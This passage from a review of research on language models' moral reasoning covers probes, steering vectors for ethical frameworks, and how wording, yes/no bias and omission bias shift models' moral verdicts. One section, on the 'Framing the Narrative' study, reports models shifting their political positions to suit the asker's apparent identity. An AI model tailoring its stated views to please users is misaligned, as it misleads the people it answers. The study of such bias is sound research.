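Shi also trained the probe on all but one source at a time and tested it on the source left out. Accuracy was 90 to 100% for three of the four sources, but 51.7% for the ETHICS deontology items. Shi attributes the low accuracy to wording, because both framings of those items begin with the same words. In the sample items, both endings also refer to a rule. One is about whether the excuse justifies setting aside the "moral rule", and the other is about whether the act is acceptable despite the "general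 prohibition". The probe failed on the items written specifically to test duties, apparently because they lacked the words that usually distinguish the framings.

### What steering changed

Shi tested whether the framing direction affects answers by adding it to the hidden states and measuring the change in the log-odds of "acceptable" or "yes" against "unacceptable" or "no". In Qwen, steering rule-framed items towards the outcome side raised the log-odds by 2.0 where the correct answer was permissive, which multiplies the odds of approval by more than seven, and by 2.9 where it was prohibitive. Steering outcome-framed items the other way lowered the log-odds by 0.6 and 1.4 respectively. At a lower steering strength, two random directions had less than half the effect of the framing direction.

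The direction clearly influences the answers, but its effect looks much like a push towards approval, since approval rose even where the correct answer was to disapprove. Shi's strongest evidence against this reading comes from ten pairs of framings that give the same scenario opposite correct answers. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a drug, a 70-year-old is first on the waiting list, and a 10-year-old also needs it. Giving it to the older patient is acceptable under the framing that cites a first-come, first-served rule, but unacceptable under the one that says the child would gain about 60 more years of life.

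Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed versions from 4 out of 10 to 7. Accuracy on the outcome-framed versions stayed at 8 out of 10, although the log-odds moved by a similar amount. Shi argues that a general push towards approval would have changed answers in both groups, but a difference of three changes to none would occur by chance about one time in five. Shi also suggests that the model was too confident about the outcome-framed versions for a push of this size to reverse its answers. If so, the results are equally consistent with a general push towards approval.

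The figures also conflict. The main results show a rise of 2.0 for rule-framed items with permissive answers, but a comparison of layers shows a fall of 1.1 for what appears to be the same intervention. Removing the direction had almost no selective effect, so the direction does not seem necessary. To learn what it adds, researchers would have to compare it with a direction built for a competing property, such as general agreement.

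Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to how someone frames a moral question. Shi avoids calling the directions "deontological" and "utilitarian" because those theories include commitments that the experiment did not test, such as adding up welfare across people. Shi argues that a model can separate the two kinds of question without having adopted a moral theory. When Shi gave Qwen neutral prompts, the model's score on the framing direction had no detectable relation to the style of reasoning it then used (a correlation of −0.06).

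Measuring success by vocabulary would hide this distinction. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) steered models between the two theories but measured success by whether the output named, or was likely to name, the intended theory.

### Following the reasoning step by step

A model's long explanation may appeal to duties in one sentence and to outcomes in the next. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about 1,200 cases in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at the case from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. Another language model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. Contractualism tests whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle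 behind an act, while contractarianism derives morality from rules that self-interested people would agree on.

The leading framework changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time, and only 16 to 18% of the responses kept the same one throughout. If the leader were picked at random at each step, these figures would be 80% and less than 1%, so the models' reasoning has some continuity. But many of the changes may be small, because the leading framework typically got about 35 points, where an even split would give each framework 20. For example, the leader changes if one step gives deontology 35 points and utilitarianism 30, and the next step reverses those scores.

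All three models leaned towards utilitarianism in the third step. Huang and colleagues point out that their instruction to consider several perspectives may have encouraged the models to weigh good and bad consequences. Even on the ETHICS deontology items, deontology led in the final step only 38 to 52% of the time.

For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the researchers trained probes to predict the mixture of frameworks from the hidden state at the end of each step. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a predicted mixture y′ matches the actual mixture y:

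D = Σ yₖ log(yₖ / y′ₖ)

For two frameworks, predicting 50/50 when the actual mixture is 70/30 gives an error of 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.08. The best probes had errors of 0.123 in Llama and 0.137 in Qwen. Always predicting the average mixture for that step gave errors of 0.159 and 0.165, so the probes reduced the error by roughly a fifth.

This method can track mixed reasons, which a yes-or-no probe cannot. However, the hidden state comes from the end of a passage the model has just written, and any mention of duties or benefits in that passage is an obvious clue to the type of reasoning. The average-mixture baseline does not use those words, so beating it does not show that the probe detects anything beyond them. A classifier that reads only the text of each step would be a better comparison.

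The evidence that the labels match human judgment is also weak. Their average cosine similarity with human scores was 0.859, but almost any two fairly even mixtures will have a high cosine similarity. For example, an uninformative split of 20 points each has a similarity of 0.89 with a split of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5.

Drawing on several frameworks does not seem to be a flaw in the models' reasoning. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, average accuracy on step-by-step answers fell from 60.8% to 53.4% when Huang and colleagues told the models to use a single framework throughout. Before steering, however, responses that kept to one framework were slightly more accurate than those that didn't. Steering had no consistent effect on this gap, which grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but disappeared in Llama.

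### Recognising a rule, knowing a duty and reasoning from one

Telling rule wording from outcome wording is the easiest of these tasks, and Shi's keyword list shows how much of it can be done without any moral knowledge. Knowing duties is harder, because a model has to judge whether an excuse is good enough. Current models do this well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority 93.9% of the time on deontology items that Machidon and colleagues selected from ETHICS.

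A model can give the right answer about a duty without giving the duty-based reason. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the toll is due. All the models marked it as morally wrong, which is a judgement about the theft. Across the deontology items, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The principle people named most often was promise-keeping, which the models cited far less.

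Two people again overlapped only slightly more in the principles they chose (0.27) than a person and a model did (0.24). The difference over relevance is more informative, because whether an excuse bears on an obligation is central to the idea of a duty.

Talking about duties does not show that a model reasons from them, either. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Models that reasoned before deciding gave more deontological reasons, while models that decided first and explained afterwards gave more consequentialist ones. If the kind of reason depends on when the model gives it, at least some of the stated reasons probably did not determine the decision. The labels are also debatable. Samway and colleagues count saving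 the vulnerable as deontological, but a utilitarian might also favour it.

A test of duty-based reasoning would have to vary duties and outcomes separately. Suppose Lena has promised to help Tom move house on Saturday, but another friend would benefit slightly more from her help. If Tom releases her from the promise, the duty disappears without changing how much either friend would benefit. If the other friend's need grows, the benefits change but the promise still stands. A model that reasons from duties as Ross understood them should change its verdict when Tom releases Lena, or when the other friend's need becomes serious enough to outweigh the promise. A utilitarian who counted only the benefits to the two friends would send Lena to the other friend whether or not Tom had released her.

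## Does steering show what a moral direction represents?

Researchers who steer a model along a moral direction usually want to show that the model uses the corresponding moral concept when it answers. For example, they build a vector by contrasting utilitarian prompts with ordinary ones, add it to the hidden states, and find that the answers become more utilitarian. This supports their conclusion only if the vector captures utilitarianism and not something else the utilitarian prompts have in common. A prompt that asks for utilitarian reasoning also asks the model to apply a theory and to spell out its reasons, and any of these differences from an ordinary prompt may explain the change in answers.

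Suppose a grader scores answers from 0 to 1 for utilitarian reasoning, and the average is 0.40 without steering, 0.41 with a random vector and 0.60 with the utilitarian vector. If a vector built from Kantian prompts also raises the utilitarian score to 0.60, the gain most likely comes from something the two vectors have in common, so it isn't good evidence that the first vector represents utilitarian reasoning.

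### What random vectors rule out

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupt unrelated answers to the same degree. The steering vectors produced an average gain of 0.124, while the controls produced almost none, so the effect depends on more than the size of the disturbance. None of the controls was a vector for a related concept, which might have the same effect.

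Other vectors sometimes work just as well as the intended one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Qwen model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.54 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.18 for a random vector and 0.61 to 0.67 for three other non-random vectors. Comparing it with only the random vector would have made the task vector look unusually effective. In a Llama model, however, the task vector had an effect of 0.82, while none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09.

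Moral concepts are closely related, so this kind of overlap is a serious possibility. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering three models towards each of 67 behaviours affected the other behaviours. Side effects were common and often asymmetric.

The format of the answers can also make steering results misleading. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random ones under several answer encodings. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding but about 0 when the researchers reversed it, so the effect did not depend only on what the answers meant. This is a concern for questionnaires like the one Yu and colleagues used, where a vector that only made higher numbers more likely would raise the score for every foundation.

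### The competing-target test

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) introduced a harder control that compares vectors for two rival ethical frameworks, Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism applies the welfare test to each act instead of to general rules. Xu and Sun built both vectors with the same method and from the same situations, then tested whether each vector led to more answers that fit its own framework than the other vector did.

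Xu and Sun used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They gave each model 64 moral situations, first with a neutral request for a decision and its reasons, then with a request to apply each framework, which they defined in the prompt. They recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 20 of 32, subtracted the neutral version from the framework version, and averaged the differences to get a vector for each framework. Two other methods, based on principal component analysis and a trained classifier, gave nearly the same vectors.

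Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded every answer for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the moral standard the answer used, how the answer applied it to the situation, and how well the standard supported the conclusion. The score was the total divided by six. An answer got no credit for naming a framework or reaching the verdict people associate with it.

Let Y_K(v_U) be the average Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and so on. The specificity of each vector is

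specificity(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

specificity(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

Xu and Sun report the average of the Kantian and utilitarian specificities, because one vector may be stronger than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.10 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.04. The Kantian specificity is then 0.06 and the utilitarian specificity is −0.06, so the average is 0. The Kantian specificity alone might look like a small success.

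A test can also fail to find a difference because it has too little data. Xu and Sun therefore chose a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083) in advance, which is half a grading point and the smallest gain they counted as useful. They classed a pair of vectors as below the margin only if a one-sided 95% upper limit for the average specificity was under 1/12 and a second statistical test gave the same result.

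### Prompts separated the frameworks, but vectors did not

On eight new situations, prompts separated the frameworks almost completely. The difference between Kantian and utilitarian prompts, measured in the same way, was between 0.74 and 0.98 in every model, whether the prompt defined the framework or only named it. For the vectors, the upper limit was at most about 0.05 for every recipe and strength Xu and Sun used. They repeated the vector test on 24 more situations with one recipe at the higher strength. Over all 32 situations, average specificity was about 0.02 in Llama, 0.01 in OLMo and 0.00 in Qwen.

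In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's answer appealed to fairness, due process and the possible harm to an innocent student, and scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When the prompt named Kantian deontology, the answer appealed to universal laws and respect for persons, and scored 1.00 for Kantian and 0 for utilitarian reasoning. Adding either steering vector barely changed the unsteered answer, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

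Some matched pairs of vectors produced the same answer word for word. At the lower strength, this happened with 20% of pairs in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. At the higher strength, the figures were 5%, 8% and 31%. This evidence doesn't depend on the grader, because identical answers must get identical scores. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed it in the same way. In Qwen, most were identical to the unsteered answer.

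The Qwen result points to a weakness in the main experiment. Even at the higher strength, the vectors were only a sixth to a half as long as the average change that a framework prompt makes to the same hidden state, and they barely affected the scores. Any two vectors with so little effect will look interchangeable, so Xu and Sun's later experiments with longer vectors are more informative.

### The shared part and the specific part

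The two vectors can be split into a part s that they share and a part d that distinguishes them:

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

Here s is half the sum of the two vectors and d is half their difference. If both vectors have length 1, s and d are at right angles, so |s|² + |d|² = 1. The cosine between the two vectors is |s|² − |d|².

Suppose d has a length of 0.25, a quarter of the length of either vector. The squared lengths of d and s sum to 1, so they are 0.0625 and 0.9375, and the cosine is 0.9375 − 0.0625 = 0.875. In two dimensions, the vectors could be (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25). Adding three times either vector to a hidden state would move it by 2.9 in the shared direction but only 0.75 in the direction that distinguishes the frameworks.

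The real vectors were close to this example. Their average cosine was 0.85 to 0.90 across models, and the specific part made up 5 to 8% of the squared length. Some overlap is inevitable because both vectors subtract the same neutral prompt. Reblitz-Richardson's vectors for unrelated concepts had an average cosine of 0.53 when they shared a baseline. But when Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone against the same neutral prompt, the cosine was only 0.2 to 0.5, so the shared baseline alone can't explain the overlap between the frameworks.

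To find out what the shared part was, Xu and Sun measured the effect of asking a model to apply an ethical framework without saying which one. The shared part was closer to this effect than to the effect of adding a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism also contained it. The shared part therefore seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It may not be specifically moral, because it had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by vectors for an economic and a legal perspective.

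*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar pattern in 13 models and six moral systems. The systems have distinguishable directions, but one direction can substitute for another when researchers intervene. Its proposed explanation is a shared representation of endorsement, or general approval. Approval is a less likely explanation for Xu and Sun's vectors because they overlap with economic and legal perspectives, and a request for legal analysis need not express approval of anything.

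### Longer vectors and a tone control

Xu and Sun also tested vectors as long as the average change the prompt produces (full length) and twice as long (double length). The table gives the average specificity for these vectors and the corresponding difference for prompts.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework prompts, with definitions | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Framework vectors, full length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
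| Framework vectors, double length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone prompts | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, full length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tone vectors, double length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At double length, the tone vectors passed the 1/12 margin in all three models, and Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second grader, gave the same result. So the test can detect a pair of vectors that do what their names suggest. The framework vectors passed the margin only in OLMo. That pass is weak support for their names, because both vectors made the answers less utilitarian, the Kantian one more than the utilitarian one. The quality of the answers also fell further than Xu and Sun's rules allowed.

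One remedy is to remove the shared part and steer along the specific direction alone. At the direction's normal length, steering this way had about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no better than a random vector of the same length as the original framework vectors. At greater lengths, it had between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of prompting while the answers stayed within the quality limits, compared with at most an eighth for a random vector of similar length. This is the best evidence that the specific direction separates the frameworks, but it depends on the grader. Claude's grades showed no gain when the edits pushed one way along that direction.

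### What a failed vector leaves open

All three models gave clearly different reasons when a prompt merely named one framework or the other, so they must have information about both. The failure of the framework vectors therefore does not show that the models cannot distinguish the two.

Another experiment suggests why the vectors failed. Xu and Sun took a neutral prompt and replaced its last token's hidden state, at every layer, with the state from a Kantian or utilitarian prompt. The model then made the same next-token prediction as after the framework prompt, but its full answers showed almost none of the effect of prompting. A language model draws on all the earlier tokens each time it produces a new one, and the earlier tokens here still came from the neutral prompt. The distinction may therefore depend on hidden states at the words of the framework instruction, which an edit at the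 end of the prompt doesn't supply.

A vector can also fail because of how researchers built it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences between positive and negative examples, which are averaged to make the vector, point in similar directions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how well vectors worked across 50 behaviours. A concept that a probe can easily detect may therefore still be hard to steer.

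Successful steering is also limited evidence of what a direction represents. The task vector that outperformed the alternatives in Llama was much longer than the changes that normally occur in the model's hidden states. A change that large may affect a model's answers even if the model never uses that direction when it answers normally.

Xu and Sun's results come from three fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and at most 32 test situations, all in English. Two language models graded the answers, and no humans checked their scores. The two graders agreed on whether the vectors passed the test, but their Kantian scores for individual answers had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.34. Almost all the framework vectors came from contrasting an instruction to apply a framework with a neutral instruction. Trained or nonlinear edits might separate the frameworks better.

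### Which moral steering claims have faced a competing target?

Yuan and colleagues came closest among the earlier experiments, because they steered towards both utilitarianism and deontology. They scored each model by dividing the probability of the word "utilitarianism" by the combined probability of "utilitarianism" and "deontology". Llama's average score was 62% without steering, 84% with the utilitarian setting and 20% with the deontological one. Vicuna's score fell from 81% to 15% with the deontological setting, but it also fell to 61% with the utilitarian one.

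This measure can't show whether both kinds of reasoning increased, because the score would stay the same if steering tripled the probability of both words. Yuan and colleagues also chose which parts of the model to edit partly by how closely those parts matched words such as "deontology", so the method may mainly affect which theory the model names. Xu and Sun tested a simpler edit based on the contrast between the frameworks, and it had only about a tenth of prompting's effect on the reasons given.

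Shi compared the rule–outcome direction with random vectors and with a direction for the verdict, but not with a direction for a competing way of framing the question. The comparison with the verdict direction raises doubts about what the rule–outcome direction represents. On cases where the right answer was permissive, the rule–outcome direction changed the log-odds of approval by 2.2, twice as much as the verdict direction (1.1), which was built to track approval. Shi measured only verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether steering would also change the kinds of reasons the model gives.

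In their main steering experiment, Yu and colleagues scored each foundation's vector only on the questions about that foundation, so they did not test whether it also changed scores on the others. Their separate care–authority direction is a partial exception, because they chose its layer by the difference between the care and authority scores. Xu and Sun's result does not carry over directly, because Yu and colleagues built their vectors from short scenarios that contain no instruction to apply a framework. But they subtracted the same convention scenarios for all five vectors, so the vectors could share a general moral component instead.

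To settle this, researchers could check whether the care vector raises care scores more than the other four vectors do, and repeat the comparison for the other foundations. Loyalty and authority would be the hardest to tell apart because their directions are nearly the same.

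## Do moral judgements hold when the same case is worded differently?

Like steering, rewording a question can change a model's answer, and anyone who can write a prompt can do it. A different answer may be a mistake if the moral facts are still the same, but good judgement if the rewording changed them.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who has hit a deer. The deer lies badly injured on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. The table gives several versions of the case, most of them invented.

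| What changes | New wording | Should the judgement change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Should the driver ask the friend to kill the deer? | |
| Synonyms | Should the driver ask the friend to put the deer down? | No |
| Order of answers | The same question, ending "No or yes?" instead of "Yes or no?" | No |
| Polarity | Should the driver refrain from asking the friend? | No, so "yes" should become "no" |
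| The default | The friend is about to kill the deer. Should the driver stop the friend? | Disputed |
| The victim | The animal is a neighbour's dog | Perhaps |
| The alternatives | A vet who could save the deer is ten minutes away | Yes |

Whether the default should affect the judgement is disputed, because changing it doesn't change the possible outcomes. A utilitarian who would ask the friend to kill the deer should also let the friend kill it when that is the default. Many deontologists think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they might refuse to ask for the killing but also refuse to prevent it.

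### Labels, order and "should"

Very small changes in wording can change a model's moral judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models made different moral choices when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings based on such choices are not valid.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on two trolley dilemmas also used to test Delphi: pulling a lever and pushing a man off a bridge. The table shows how often two of the models answered "yes" to the sacrifice.

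| Wording | GPT-4o, lever | GPT-4o, push | GPT-4o-mini, lever | GPT-4o-mini, push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case named only, "Should I …?" | 14% | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| Same, with "No or Yes" | 14% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Case described in full | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible …?" | 99% | 0% | 100% | 92% |

GPT-4o's 14% is weak evidence of a deontologist's reluctance to sacrifice anyone, because 69% of its replies to that wording were refusals or gave no clear answer. It always chose the lever under Himmelreich's wording, but it opposed pushing the man under every wording.

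GPT-4o-mini's "yes" is weak evidence of any moral view, because the model also answered "yes" to the lever question when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Its jump from 0% to 92% might otherwise seem defensible, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o's rate for the first lever question was 30% on one day and 14% nine days later, even though the wording was identical.

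### "Must" and "ought"

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether words such as "must" make models treat ordinary statements as obligations. They took 445 items from the deontology part of ETHICS as examples of real duties, and 445 from the commonsense part as examples of ordinary statements. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked seven models whether each sentence was "deontic", a technical term for statements about obligation.

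GPT-4o classed 2% of the ordinary statements as deontic without the added words and 98% with them. For the five other models with detailed results, the rate rose from 0–4% to 54–96%. The researchers also compared GPT-4o with people on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation).

| Items | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties, no added word | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Duties, added word | 4.17 | 4.95 |
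| Ordinary statements, no added word | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary statements, added word | 3.33 | 4.90 |

The added word raised people's ratings of ordinary statements by 1.43 points and GPT-4o's by 4.80. GPT-4o also gave low ratings to duties stated without such a word, although people rated those duties well above ordinary statements.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. "You must take an umbrella" is a statement about obligation, even if nobody is obliged to take one, so calling it deontic is defensible. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models gave ordinary statements scores near zero, with or without the added word. The added word still changed the scores from other models.

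Adding "must" or a similar word also had little effect on a task closer to moral reasoning, and the effect had no consistent direction. The models read 110 short scenarios in which someone had an obligation but circumstances prevented them from meeting it, and had to decide whether the obligation still applied. A model may therefore rely on keywords to label a sentence but not to decide what someone has to do.

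As a remedy, the researchers put four labelled examples in the prompt and asked for reasoning. Across six models, 28% of ordinary statements with an added word were then judged to be obligations, down from 88%, while the share for duties stayed at 95%. But the examples used for ordinary statements included sentences with "must" that were not obligations, while those used for duties left such words out. Someone using the remedy on mixed text would not know in advance which examples to choose. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

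### Preferring "no" and preferring to do nothing

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on. This is a yes–no bias, since the two answers recommend opposite choices. Omission bias is a preference for whatever requires no action. A model with this bias would stay on a call that had already started, but would also stay with a roommate who was already asking for help.

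*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In questions about helping others, both people and models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action. When it meant doing nothing, people still chose it about half the time, but the models chose it 99.25% of the time. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

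Training for use as a chatbot may cause both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had them, while the version without that training and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither.

Lee, Song and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs like the two versions of the deer case. The share of pairs where a model answered "no" to both questions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini answered "yes" to both questions in another 23% of pairs, so it was not the most consistent model. In all three model families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often.

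They call a double "no" omission bias, but in their test "no" always means doing nothing. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100%, even if it didn't favour inaction. Asking "Should the driver let the friend go ahead?" would help separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no", because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the double "no" answers on average, while asking it to argue against its first answer increased them. Stating a principle also led to more double "yes" answers, so some of the improvement only replaced one inconsistency with another.

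*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several of these effects in ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and varied which answer was listed first. Let d be the rate at which a model endorses the action when endorsing it requires answering "yes", minus the rate when endorsing it requires answering "no". A consistent model has a d of 0.

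For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d was −0.91 when "yes" was listed first. Huang's other figures imply that it was −0.49 when "no" was listed first. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the model's bias towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias towards whichever option was listed last.

GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its d was only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer. It tended to choose approval when asked whether it approved, and opposition when asked whether it opposed. In the yes/no format, a bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this. Every model had at least one measurable bias, so the problem persists in recent models, although all the biases were small in Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting.

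### When the facts of the case change

A model that never changed its answer would also do badly, because it would ignore details that matter. Sauter and Schirmer tested models on basic dilemmas and on versions with three kinds of added detail: the benefit of breaking a rule, vivid descriptions of suffering, and a close relationship with the person at risk. In the hostage case, for example, the hostages become "your family". The available actions and their consequences stay the same.

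Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not depend on how strictly a model kept to rules in the basic version. On average, models responded most to stated benefits and least to relationships. People showed the reverse order, shifting by 8 points for benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for relationships.

Whether these shifts are mistakes depends partly on moral theory. A deontologist may recognise special duties to family, while a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally should not favour family members. Adding "terrified screams" makes suffering more vivid without making it worse. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions. If a sentence about the weather also moved the answers by 5 points, much of the apparent sensitivity to context would be a response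 to any extra text.

They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with the average difference between its hidden states for the expanded and basic versions. Adding this vector increased the effect of context, and subtracting it removed or reversed the effect. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points. However, the average gave more weight to dilemmas where context had made the model more likely to favour breaking the rule, so the vector may just push towards rule-breaking. This could be tested by adding the vector in contexts that favour keeping the rule. Their effect should get stronger if the vector increases sensitivity to context, and weaker if it pushes towards rule-breaking.

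Changing the question can also change which moral foundation appears in the answer. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about witnesses to crimes by strangers, colleagues, friends and relatives. The models' median rate of "yes" answers was above 90% when they were asked whether reporting the crime is right. The rate was much lower when they were asked whether people do report such crimes, and it fell as the relationship became closer. In one case, where the witness's best friend committed a burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini used mostly fairness words to explain why reporting was right and mostly loyalty words to explain why people wouldn't do it.

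What is right and what people do are different questions, so differing answers to them need not be inconsistent, although the paper treats them that way. More interestingly, the answers to "Do you report it?" resembled the judgements of what is right much more than the predictions about people.

### The asker's politics

Models can also give different moral reasons when assigned different political identities. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* describes a 2023 study in which Gabriel Simmons gave models a scenario, a liberal or conservative identity, and a verdict to justify. With a conservative identity, the justifications relied more on foundations such as loyalty and purity. Larger models generally imitated the political groups better. However, the models were following an instruction to adopt an identity, which is different from adapting to the person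 asking.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested more directly whether models adapt their answers to the person asking. They gave nine models short biographies of imaginary users, followed by survey questions on political topics. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The users' race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

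Politically loaded terms changed some of the models' positions even without a biography. Replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", and making similar changes on other topics, reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Each term implies a judgement about the people it describes, so these changes also altered the meaning. The study covers fairly recent models but measures only their positions on the issues. Researchers could test whether the models' moral reasons also follow the asker's politics by asking for explanations and comparing the moral foundations mentioned in them.

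### A judgement behind the wording, or only wording?

A model may form a stable moral judgement that the wording then overrides, or its measured judgement may be little more than a response to the wording. Himmelreich points out that researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it has a stable disposition or constructs a new answer each time.

Huang's results are some evidence that models' moral judgements are stable. Besides the yes/no questions, Huang asked for ratings on 24 differently worded scales and for decisions in the models' own words. Across dilemmas, the ratings and free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87. But Huang changed only the questions, not the stories, and the models may have seen these well-known dilemmas in training. The agreement could therefore depend on familiar stories, and might not hold if the stories were rewritten.

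Unstable answers are also compatible with a stable judgement that a case is close. Huang modelled the probability of endorsing an action as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's underlying position, from −1 to 1, m is the push from the wording, and s determines how gradually the answers change. Suppose m and s are both 0.3. If θ is 0, the two wordings give probabilities of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. If θ is 0.9, they give 98% and 88%, a gap of only 10 points. The same bias therefore makes a model look less stable on hard dilemmas than on easy ones, which can hide it.

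To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to vary the moral facts and the wording independently while recording hidden states. For instance, they could word the deer case in ten ways, each with one version where nobody can save the deer and one where a vet can. They would train a probe on other cases and other wordings to detect whether an act is justified. If the probe's score changed when a vet could save the deer but stayed steady across the ten wordings, even where the model's answer flipped, that would suggest a stable judgement. If the score flipped along with the answer, the probe would probably be detecting wording, as Xu and colleagues' probes on ETHICS seem to have done.

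The ten wordings would have to differ in the description of the case as well as in the final question. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden states for the description cannot depend on a question that comes after it. A probe applied to those states would give the same score for every question, even if the model had no stable judgement.

Even if the probe's score stayed the same across all ten wordings, that would not show that the model uses the judgement. To test this, the researcher could estimate the effect of each wording from non-moral questions, such as whether a bridge is long, and subtract it from the hidden states just before the answer. If the answers to all ten wordings then agreed with the probe, the wording had probably been overriding a judgement. If they still disagreed, the probe may have found information that the model does not use to answer.

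## Do moral representations carry over to other languages and cultures?

Suppose people in one country mostly accept divorce and people in another mostly condemn it. A model scores "She divorced her husband" at +0.4 in the first country's language, which fits opinion there, and gives the same score to the translation in the second country's language. Its right–wrong direction works in both languages, but the second score misrepresents what speakers of that language think. To match both groups, the model would have to give different scores to two sentences with the same meaning.

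Whether a moral direction works in another language is therefore a separate question from whether it reflects the views of that language's speakers. High agreement between languages is good evidence that the direction works, but it may also be evidence that the direction doesn't reflect those speakers' views. A high correlation may also hide real disagreement. Suppose two communities rate ten statements and agree on eight, rating four of them +1 and four −1. They take opposite sides on the other two, which one community rates +0.5 and −0.5 and the other rates −0.5 and +0.5. The correlation between their ratings is (8 − 0.5) / (8 + 0.5) = 0.88, even though they disagree on a fifth of the statements.

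### MoralDirection in five languages

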